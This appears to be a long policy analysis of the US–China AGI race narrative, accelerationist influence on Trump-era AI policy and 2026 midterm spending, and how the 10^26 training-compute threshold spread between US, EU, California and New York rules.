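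Both citations are fair, because the commission did make the recommendation. But a reader who sees it in several places may think several groups independently found evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, when the original report contained none.

*America's Superintelligence Project* claims that "all of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Its main concern is Chinese espionage and sabotage. If the labs have been infiltrated, the United States would gain little by developing AI faster, because China would also benefit from every improvement. The government would need to secure the labs first.

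### One claim, three policies

People with opposite aims can cite the race with China because the four-part claim leaves out whether anyone could control AGI. Those who expect the winner to control it will want the United States to win, while those who expect it to escape control will see little difference between an American AGI and a Chinese one.

Kuiken accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way", but his main concern was which government would hold the power. He told Axios that he would choose American democracy over the Chinese government any day. The day after the commission's report, Tegmark (2024) replied in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that "an AGI race is a suicide race". The two disagreed more about whether anyone could control the system than about China.

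Aschenbrenner's position lies between them. He took loss of control seriously but thought that a big lead was the best protection against it. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to solve a safety problem, while one only two months ahead would not dare. He considered a treaty "fanciful" because either side could break it by racing ahead in secret and gain a decisive advantage. His argument works only if the leader does pause, and a government that fears China enough to build AGI quickly may never consider its lead big enough to do so.

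Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025 that the United States was in two races. The first was a familiar contest with China for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. The second was a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time and our own creation".

To win the first race, Beall wanted tighter protection of American technology, less regulation, faster military adoption and more sales of American AI abroad. He said the second race could not be won, "only survived", and suggested narrow talks with Beijing that might lead to a treaty if each side could check the other's compliance. Accelerationists and safety campaigners could therefore both quote from his five-minute testimony.

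The two races are hard to separate in practice, because the same companies run both with the same chips and often the same models. Deregulation meant to help sell American AI would also help companies build superintelligence. Beall first said that the second race was not a typical race between two nations, but near the end he called it "the ASI [artificial superintelligence] race with China".

At the hearing, members of Congress heard the case for a treaty from Beall, who also wanted to beat China. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, as the USCC had reported. There is no evidence that Beall's testimony helped bring about the further talks of 2026.

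### The missile gap

Lovely compares the commission's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had far more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and helped justify a huge military build-up. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

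The missile gap comparison fits Helberg's remark better than it fits the commission's report. The missile gap was a false claim that the Soviet Union was ahead, whereas the commission accepted that the United States led. The report's weakness was its lack of evidence about what China intended. Intentions are also harder to verify than missiles, which satellites can count.

The Manhattan Project itself may be a closer parallel. The United States began the project partly out of fear of a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. By the time American officials learned this, their own project was so far along that they continued it.

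Lovely also cites China's 2017 AI plan as evidence of its aims. The plan set a target of world leadership by 2030, but its goal for the size of the industry was 1 trillion yuan, close to ordinary market projections for 2030. A country expecting AGI would have set a much higher goal. This is decent evidence about China's aims in 2017 but weak evidence about 2024, because ChatGPT had changed most governments' expectations in between, and published plans do not reveal secret ones.

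His article also includes a comment by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, relaying Steve Hsu's impressions from meetings with Chinese researchers, investors and officials. Hsu reported that nobody there wanted to spend a billion dollars on a single training run without clear support from the top. The people he met expected China to wait for an American breakthrough, copy it and sell it more cheaply. The account is second-hand, but Hsu had no obvious reason to play down China's ambitions, since he had long argued that it would overtake the West in science.

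Gwern then questioned what an American victory would achieve, arguing that if the United States built AGI a year before China, Beijing would see that it was possible and start its own crash programme. The United States would have one year to stop it, and Gwern could not think of a plausible way to do so without a cyberattack, a war or a deal. The race would then have prompted the Chinese programme that was used to justify it. This worry has also divided the safety community over its own part in spreading the idea of a race.

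Supporters of the recommendation got their best argument against its critics in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model much closer to the American ones than many people had expected. The commission's vice-chair, Randall Schriver, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" while the new administration considered tighter export controls. The release showed that Kuiken was right to expect surprises, but a private company's success is not evidence of a state programme to build AGI.

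### Chinese AI in late 2026

By late 2026 there was much more evidence about China, a lot of it from congressional committees that want a tougher policy and have reason to stress the threat. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It found that American companies already use them widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. The committee thinks much of China's apparent progress came from extracting the abilities of American models, for example by training Chinese models on answers from American ones. It also describes the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on China.

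The committee draws a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese company whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through American networks before Congress paid to remove it. Huawei won customers without first inventing a decisive technology. The report's five main findings do not include a claim that Beijing is running a crash programme for AGI.

China is also short of computing power. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which heard Beall, concluded that China still cannot make frontier AI chips in the quantity or quality it needs. Its developers therefore have weaker chips, depend on foreign cloud services and produce models that lag behind. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the USCC's own researchers, argues, however, that open models need less computing power to run, so China can put them into its factories and collect valuable industrial data even if export controls on chips work. Experts brought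 together by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) that January likewise warned against describing the competition as a simple race to AGI, because American companies pursue breakthroughs while China concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries.

China's leaders clearly have large ambitions in AI. A 2026 wire story, *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial*, quotes the Select Committee's conclusion that Beijing "wants control of the full AI stack", from chips to finished applications. The USCC's *Research* page lists a November bulletin on Chinese plans to restrict exports of frontier AI models, which suggests that Beijing considers its best models strategically important. Neither fact shows that China has an AGI project, but they make the picture of an indifferent China in Gwern's 2024 comment look out of date.

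Rapid progress in AI has made it easier to believe that AGI is near. There is strong evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but still little evidence that it wants to reach AGI first. It now looks less likely that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead, because Chinese companies have repeatedly copied American ones.

A lead could still last if AI systems began to improve themselves quickly. Aschenbrenner thought that even a lead of a few months might then be decisive. A country with a copied model but fewer chips could also run fewer automated researchers. The possibility of rapid self-improvement therefore strengthens the case for chip controls and better security at AI companies. It is a much weaker argument for a crash programme, which would give China more to copy if security stayed poor.

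### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the programme. In February 2025 the commissioners were still promoting it to lawmakers, who were busy with a budget bill. In December 2025 Congress set up a Pentagon committee to study advanced AI, not to build AGI, and the law does not mention a race.

The commission also turned to other priorities. The USCC's *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025) first proposes a single agency to run export controls and sanctions. Its second key recommendation, on advanced technology, is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it concerns AGI. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) reports that the commission also made the first-mover argument for quantum technology, warning that whoever led in it would control the encryption of the digital economy. Radio Free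 Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that the commission issued 30 more recommendations in November 2026, emphasizing AI, chips and data security.

Kuiken still stood by the AGI proposal and told ChinaTalk that the commission had been "way ahead of the curve". The host, Jordan Schneider, replied that the commission had not needed the government, because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism handled it for you". Private investors had paid for the race that the commission wanted, but this did not provide the government protection against theft that Aschenbrenner thought the United States needed in order to lead.

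## Accelerationist ideas in the US government and in election campaigns

Some investors who funded the AI boom believe that building AI faster is a moral duty. Since 2025, a few people from their circle have written AI policy in the White House, while others have spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections.

### The manifesto and effective accelerationism

Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023 on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm he runs with Ben Horowitz. It contains about 108 statements in 15 parts, according to Wikipedia's article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen denied that the text was political or utopian, but Meyer (2023) thought it was both, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

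Andreessen makes speculative claims about where growth leads. He thinks the world's population could "quite easily expand to 50 billion people or more" (quoted in Jones 2023) and then spread to other planets. He expects AI and cheap energy to reinforce each other until both are abundant, which would lower the price of almost everything. He also argues against delaying AI, calling deaths that a delayed system could have prevented a form of murder.

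The claim that delaying AI would cause deaths is the most useful to a politician. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, roughly 600,000 more people would die because of a year's delay. Campaigners for a pause seldom mention this. But with about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so this calculation cannot settle the argument. Andreessen avoids the problem by denying the risk. In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error.

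Andreessen's manifesto lists enemies, including the precautionary principle, "tech ethics" and "risk management", but makes few policy demands and proposes no law. In his June essay, which is more specific, he argues that companies of every size should be free to build AI as fast as they can, that open-source AI should spread without restriction, and that the United States should use its companies and government together to stay ahead of China. He also accuses large companies of wanting safety rules in order to shut out start-ups.

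Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a slightly older online movement whose name mocks effective altruism. Its best-known founder was known only as "Beff Jezos" until Forbes identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The founders argued that thermodynamics favours systems that capture and use more energy, so civilisation should keep growing and building smarter machines, even if its descendants are not biological. The physics is loose, and a tendency in nature would not show that people ought to follow it. Andreessen named Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of his manifesto but argued mostly from economics.

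### From the podcast to the White House

These ideas entered the government most directly through two appointments. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, is a venture capitalist who held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in 2024. He co-hosts the podcast All-In and has said he never expected to go into government until Trump appeared on it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser, used to work at Andreessen Horowitz. Over six months the two men produced the administration's AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 recommendations, according to *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025).

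The plan's launch on 23 July 2025 was a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race". All-In hosted it with Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. Jacob Helberg, a co-founder of Hill and Valley, had helped write the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's AGI recommendation. The guests included Vance, a former venture capitalist, and the chief executives of Nvidia and AMD, which both sell AI chips. Goldman names no guest who was likely to argue against the plan. Vance said that if Americans "regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders". David Friedberg, an All-In host, told the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs".

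All this is strong evidence that policymakers were exposed to the manifesto's ideas, since a former employee of Andreessen's firm helped write the policy. It does not show that the manifesto persuaded anyone. Sacks and Krishnan were already technology investors, who often dislike regulation for reasons unrelated to any theory of civilisation. Andreessen's own move towards Trump also had ordinary causes. Wikipedia's article cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires led Andreessen to change sides.

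### What the official texts share with the manifesto

Trump signed an order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" on 23 January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's AI order. He told officials to undo measures taken under Biden's order and to write an action plan within 180 days, which was published in July. On 11 February Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

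| Andreessen's idea (2023) | Where it appears in 2025 | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies use safety rules to keep out rivals | Vance's Paris speech | free-market economics; Vance's distrust of big technology companies |
| Governments should remove obstacles to AI | January order, Paris speech, Action Plan | Trump's 2019 order on AI; the 2024 Republican platform |
| AI needs plentiful energy | Action Plan | data centre owners' need for electricity |
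| Open-source AI should spread freely | Action Plan | competition from free Chinese models |
| America must beat China | January order, Action Plan | a view common in both parties |
| Slowing AI causes deaths | no clear counterpart | |
| The population could reach 50 billion | no clear counterpart | |

The first row is the closest match because the argument is specific. Vance told his audience that when a huge company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. He had made a similar point as a senator in July 2024, a year after Andreessen's essay. He could have borrowed the argument from Andreessen, but economists had been describing how industries capture their regulators since at least the 1970s.

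Trump's own record explains the plan's deregulation better than Andreessen's manifesto does. His 2019 order on AI directed agencies to reduce barriers to the technology, more than four years before the manifesto. The administration's use of the word "accelerate" for the plan's first pillar is weak evidence of accelerationist influence, since the National Institutes of Health has run an Accelerating Medicines Partnership since 2014.

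Parts of the plan also contradict the manifesto. The plan recommended testing advanced models for national security risks and funding research on how to control them, which is close to the "risk management" Andreessen had listed as an enemy. It also recommended limiting China's access to American technology and keeping "ideological bias" out of models that the government buys, both of which require officials to interfere in the market. The administration adopted many of the accelerationists' policy demands, or at least policies that matched them, including building power stations, but left out their boldest speculative claims, such as the prediction about 50 billion people.

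### The fight over state laws

Accelerationists had more trouble getting a single, light set of federal AI rules that would override state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI rules as part of a large budget bill. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, then abandoned it less than a day later. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

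Sacks had pushed for the moratorium, while some of Trump's populist allies fought it. Vance carried messages between them, according to the Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI rules, though he promised to protect children online and limit the damage from data centres.

Business interest alone can explain this demand, since a company that sells nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than 50. The AI Now Institute, which writes from the critical framing, points out that AI companies spent 2023 insisting that they favoured regulation. Their enthusiasm faded once they had a government that shared their dislike of particular rules. At least for the companies, the timing suggests lobbying more than conviction.

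### The Mythos call

The administration's position began to change in April 2026. After a White House briefing on the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, Vance called the heads of the largest AI companies, including Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk. He worried that such models could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments could not cope. "We all need to work together on this," he told them, according to people familiar with the call.

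Officials then became involved in decisions about model releases, which the administration had wanted to leave to companies. They asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos to more organisations, and OpenAI consulted them before previewing its most advanced cyber model. The White House considered an executive order setting up formal oversight of the most advanced systems, and its chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the likely process to the approval of new drugs. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy regulation, objected that this "would upend President Trump's current pro-growth AI policy".

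Sacks said on All-In that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that it wasn't one, "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do", meaning that they used the same tools to strengthen their defences. That would require small hospitals and water companies to do so in time, and Vance doubted they would.

Vance had read AI 2027 a year earlier without changing policy. The Mythos briefing was different because it described what a model could already do to targets a politician could name. An official who rejects every forecast about superintelligence can still worry about an attack on a water plant. The Journal's account relies on unnamed sources, but the request to Anthropic and Hassett's public remarks suggest that the change was real. Some officials and congressional aides feared it was an overreaction and a reversal of the administration's policy.

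### Trump in September 2026

Trump signed an executive order on AI not long afterwards, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, but by September he was again playing down the danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation had set off a week of alarm. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis said they supported a coordinated industry slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement in favour of one. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Trump responded the next day by accepting that "we can put up guardrails" but blaming "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen". He gave no details of the rules he might accept, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

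That week Trump also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The phrase "full speed ahead", often used to describe his stance, comes from the headline of Oliphant (2026), *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*. Oliphant reports that Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, joined Bernie Sanders in asking for a slower AI race.

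Trump's claim is as speculative as the warnings he dismissed. He said that the winner of the race would win outright and stated without qualification that the dangers "won't happen", whereas Hubinger had at least given odds. Trump's position also does not fit the usual story about industry influence well, because the chief executives had asked for a slowdown and he refused. His reasons sounded more like the ones he gave before 2026, about China and growth.

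Voters sided with the executives in polling cited by *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026): 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

### Who paid for the midterms

The dispute entered the 2026 midterms through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote light AI regulation and a national framework. Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its largest donors. NOTUS (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of 2025.

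Its main opponent, the Public First network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections, though Amodei gave $1 million himself. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates they associated with the AI industry. Their supporters include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

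Spending totals vary by tracker. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage counts $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the accelerationist side and $44.4 million from groups wanting safeguards or opposing the industry. By Gage's count, the accelerationists were outspent, although Leading the Future started with far more money than it spent on candidates and still had over $20 million at the end.

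The much larger figure of $250 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) covers both AI and cryptocurrency, with cryptocurrency accounting for about $170 million. White found that the two industries had put $74.7 million into the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million into the winning side. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million of that on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the comparison gives little information about AI.

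### A primary in New York and a Democratic wave

In June, the two big networks both spent the most on the same candidate, Alex Bores, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total a little lower, at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

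This race is the best available test of the money's effect, because both candidates were Democrats and a national swing between the parties could not decide it. The side that spent nearly twice as much lost. Leading the Future defeated the man it had targeted, but the winner also supported AI safety, so it is hard to call this a victory for light regulation. By late June, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies had got very little in return for their spending across 35 elections.

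Leading the Future then retreated, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. By Sledge's count, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general election races. The tactic of backing likely winners comes from the crypto industry's Fairshake network, which uses it to reward loyalty and raise its success rate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this inflates the record. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The record matters because lawmakers who think a group can end their careers may vote its way without receiving any money.

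The results in November were poor for accelerationists.

| Network | Record in the general election, by Gage's count |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | lost the three competitive races it chose; won in safe seats and one Florida race |
| Public First | its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | all 11 of their targets lost |

The largest defeat was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The 11 defeats in the last row cover ten people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio and he is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans.

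Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. Public First's results follow party lines almost exactly, as they would have if its advertisements had changed no votes. Brad Carson, who helps lead the network, said afterwards, "We showed our might," but the results are weak evidence for that.

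Campaign spending also did little to spread accelerationist ideas. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that advertisements from AI groups often did not mention AI, including one for Chris Gober, a Republican backed by Leading the Future in Texas. Voters who saw it may have learned about Gober, but not about the abundance AI might bring or the harm of delaying it. Such spending influences the candidate, who knows who paid for the advertisement.

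### Did AI decide votes?

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. He had little reason to understate AI's influence, as his publication covers AI and depends on a funder that considers it a grave risk. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) added in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI was probably connected to issues that did move voters, such as the economy and anger about corruption. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* went further, attributing the Democratic wins partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

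An NBC exit poll supports the stronger view, since 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But people can name several major factors, and a voter who cared about AI may have planned to vote Democratic anyway. The clearest result was on data centres, which lost in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Those voters were judging particular buildings and their effects on bills and water, which did not require an opinion about AGI.

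The elections may still weaken accelerationists in Congress. Hashim expects members to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs and thinks a strong law on advanced AI has become much more likely. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future replied that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares".

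### Do accelerationists just serve investors?

Andreessen answers this charge directly in his manifesto. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the public gets the rest, mostly through lower prices. Andreessen concludes that technological innovation in a market is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to one. On this view, investors get rich, but helping them is the most efficient way to help everyone else.

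Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that investors' gains need not be the public's losses. But it is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, when rivals could usually copy an invention and push its price down. A few companies whose AI systems could do most jobs might keep a much larger share of the gains. Even 2% of an enormous sum is a strong motive to lobby, so investors can shape policy for their own benefit even if the estimate is right.

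Accelerationists also make the same accusation against their opponents. Andreessen Horowitz says it speaks for "Little Tech", the start-ups that cannot afford the lawyers that heavy regulation requires. After the chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (Ossowski, 2026) praised Trump for choosing open competition over the leading firms' proposal. It is reasonable to worry that a slowdown agreed among the leaders could protect them from challengers. But Andreessen Horowitz makes its money by investing in start-ups and also holds shares in OpenAI, so its beliefs and interests coincide on almost every AI policy. Its donations therefore can't show which it is acting on, whereas Coxon's lost shares were at least evidence that he meant what he said.

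## How rules and terms spread from one government to another

Once one government has written a speculative idea into law, others can reuse the text without revisiting the argument behind it. Shipan and Volden's four mechanisms (learning from results, competing for business, imitating a leader, and coercion from above) explain part of this spread. But two laws can also look alike because the same experts advised on both, or because both governments were reacting to the same event. The compute threshold is a good case for separating these explanations because a specific number is easier to trace between laws than a general idea.

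### Where 10^26 came from

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called for governments to oversee models that might do great harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. They saw no sign that any existing model could do this, but wanted oversight to begin before a company built one that could. Nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the proposal needed a measure that companies know in advance and that tends to rise with ability. The number of arithmetic operations used in training meets both requirements. Because large training runs are expensive, a rule based on this number would also mostly affect rich companies.

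They mentioned 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as an example in an appendix and said they had no definite recommendation. In a footnote, they estimated that this much computing would cost nearly $100 million or more. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used to train AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 25,000 of them would take about 21 weeks to reach 10^26.

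Anderljung and colleagues also anticipated that better training methods would let companies build more capable models with the same number of operations, so models below the threshold would become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation.

### From Washington to Brussels

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the same figure. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. The order made the figure provisional by telling the Commerce Department to write fuller technical conditions, but did not include a formula for lowering it.

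The match in number, purpose and date suggests that the White House drew on the same pool of experts, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but it doesn't prove this. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), so anyone who wanted a round number above the best existing model's total might have picked 10^26 independently. None of the four mechanisms explains this step, because no other government had yet put such a threshold into force.

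EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act less than six weeks later and set their threshold at 10^25. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses "systemic risk". The model's developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can change the threshold and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

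The EU measured training compute, as the American executive order had, but set its threshold ten times lower, which is evidence against simple imitation. The EU also had no results to learn from, because the order was a few weeks old and no known model had reached its threshold. Competition for AI companies doesn't explain the stricter rule either, since it would have pushed the EU towards a looser one than Washington's. The similarity is easier to explain by shared expert advice and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, although EU negotiators may have found the method easier to defend once the White House had used it.

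GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of the American one. Judged by training compute alone, it counts as a systemic risk under the EU's rules but does not need to be reported to the US government.

The two texts also count computing differently. The EU Act's preamble includes the computing used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) and for generating artificial training data. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that Biden's order left unclear whether these count. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^24 operations for the main training run and 2 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the EU's threshold, but the main run alone does not.

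### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The cost figure was in the 2023 paper's footnote but not in Biden's order, which suggests the drafters used the expert literature as well as the federal text. The estimate was common by then, so they could have found it elsewhere.

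A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 addressed the problem of compute thresholds becoming outdated by covering any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained on 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause would have covered efficient models, but it would have required developers to predict performance before training, which the compute threshold was supposed to avoid. Legislators later dropped the clause and assigned a state agency to update the threshold from 2027.

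Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He asked whether the state should rely on cost and the number of computations or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He also asked three academics to lead a study, which was published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Bommasani and colleagues advised against using training compute alone. If the state did use it, they recommended treating it as an easy-to-apply first filter and letting officials change the threshold or replace the measure. They also warned against general measures of company size, because DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build an influential model.

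SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, only partly follows this advice. It still defines a frontier model by a training threshold of 10^26 operations, but it added a test of company size and reserves its fullest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027. California's experience with SB 1047 had mostly taught it what the governor would veto. Nobody yet knew whether a compute threshold made anyone safer.

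The original version of New York's RAISE Act used the same two thresholds as SB 1047, 10^26 operations and $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53, and presented it as building on California's law. This is the clearest case of imitation in the series because New York credited California. Competition between states probably contributed, since companies prefer one set of rules and can threaten to move jobs elsewhere. The Trump administration's attempts to override state AI laws also gave the two states a reason to show that their rules did not conflict.

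| Text | Line | Other test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | 10^26 | none | revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Commission can add models | law |
| SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 | training cost above $100 million | vetoed |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | law |
| RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | training cost at first, later close to SB 53 | law |

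In September 2024, Belfield wrote that 10^26 "has emerged as a standard". In January 2025, the Biden administration used the number again in an export rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, to decide which models needed special controls. The 2023 paper had offered it as a rough sign that a model needed safety checks. Officials were now using it to decide who could receive a model, partly because it was already familiar.

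### The people behind several texts

Markus Anderljung, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield helped write the 2023 paper and later reviewed a draft of the California report. Helen Toner and Rishi Bommasani commented on the paper. Toner then reviewed the California draft, and Bommasani was one of the report's two lead writers. Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, another reviewer of the California draft, also helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act.

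Haas's theory would predict this overlap. Officials in several places faced the same technical question and turned to the same small group, so their laws could resemble each other even if no official had read another government's text. The overlap also makes the governments' agreement weaker evidence that the threshold is right.

Shared advisers did not always agree, however. Sara Hooker, one of the 2023 paper's many listed authors, published a critique of compute thresholds in 2024, warning that they might soon be obsolete. The paper had stated that its listed authors did not necessarily endorse all its claims. The California reviewers also included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about AI forecasts.

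### How the number aged

In 2025 researchers mainly worried that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 operations. They also estimated that a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, would cover about 15 new models a year. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that regulators would have to raise fixed thresholds or cope with a large number of models.

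Later evidence suggested the opposite error, that the 10^26-operation threshold misses some frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. A colleague clarified that the figures include training after the main run, so the models do not fall under the threshold because that training was left out (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A commenter replied that the largest models, such as Mythos, could still be above it, since Kaplan had said only "most".

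Better methods explain much of this. If companies needed only a third as many operations each year to reach the same ability, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, below even the EU's threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year.

Companies can also give a model more computing power while it answers a question. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount at that stage can make up for about 100 times less computing power in training. The computing power used to answer questions doesn't count towards the thresholds.

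In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computing used in the main training run, because later stages usually used about 1% as much. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* found that this approach was reasonable when the EU drafted its AI Act but had become much less so, because developers now rely heavily on later stages of training.

A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models from less efficient developers while missing powerful ones from the most efficient. Kaplan's statement also showed how little outsiders knew, because lists of the models above each threshold depend on estimates of figures that companies keep secret. Bommasani and colleagues had warned about rules that let companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, noting that under an earlier New York rule on AI, few companies decided that they were.

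### Was it only a first filter?

Defenders of thresholds reply that they never meant the number to measure danger. Heim and Koessler proposed that regulators use it as an initial filter to choose which models to examine, then base a company's obligations on closer tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Leonie Koessler wrote with Jonas Schuett and Anderljung, takes the same position. Heim and Koessler also wrote that regulators should update the threshold. They could lower it as training becomes more efficient, or raise it if evidence shows that the models it covers are fairly harmless.

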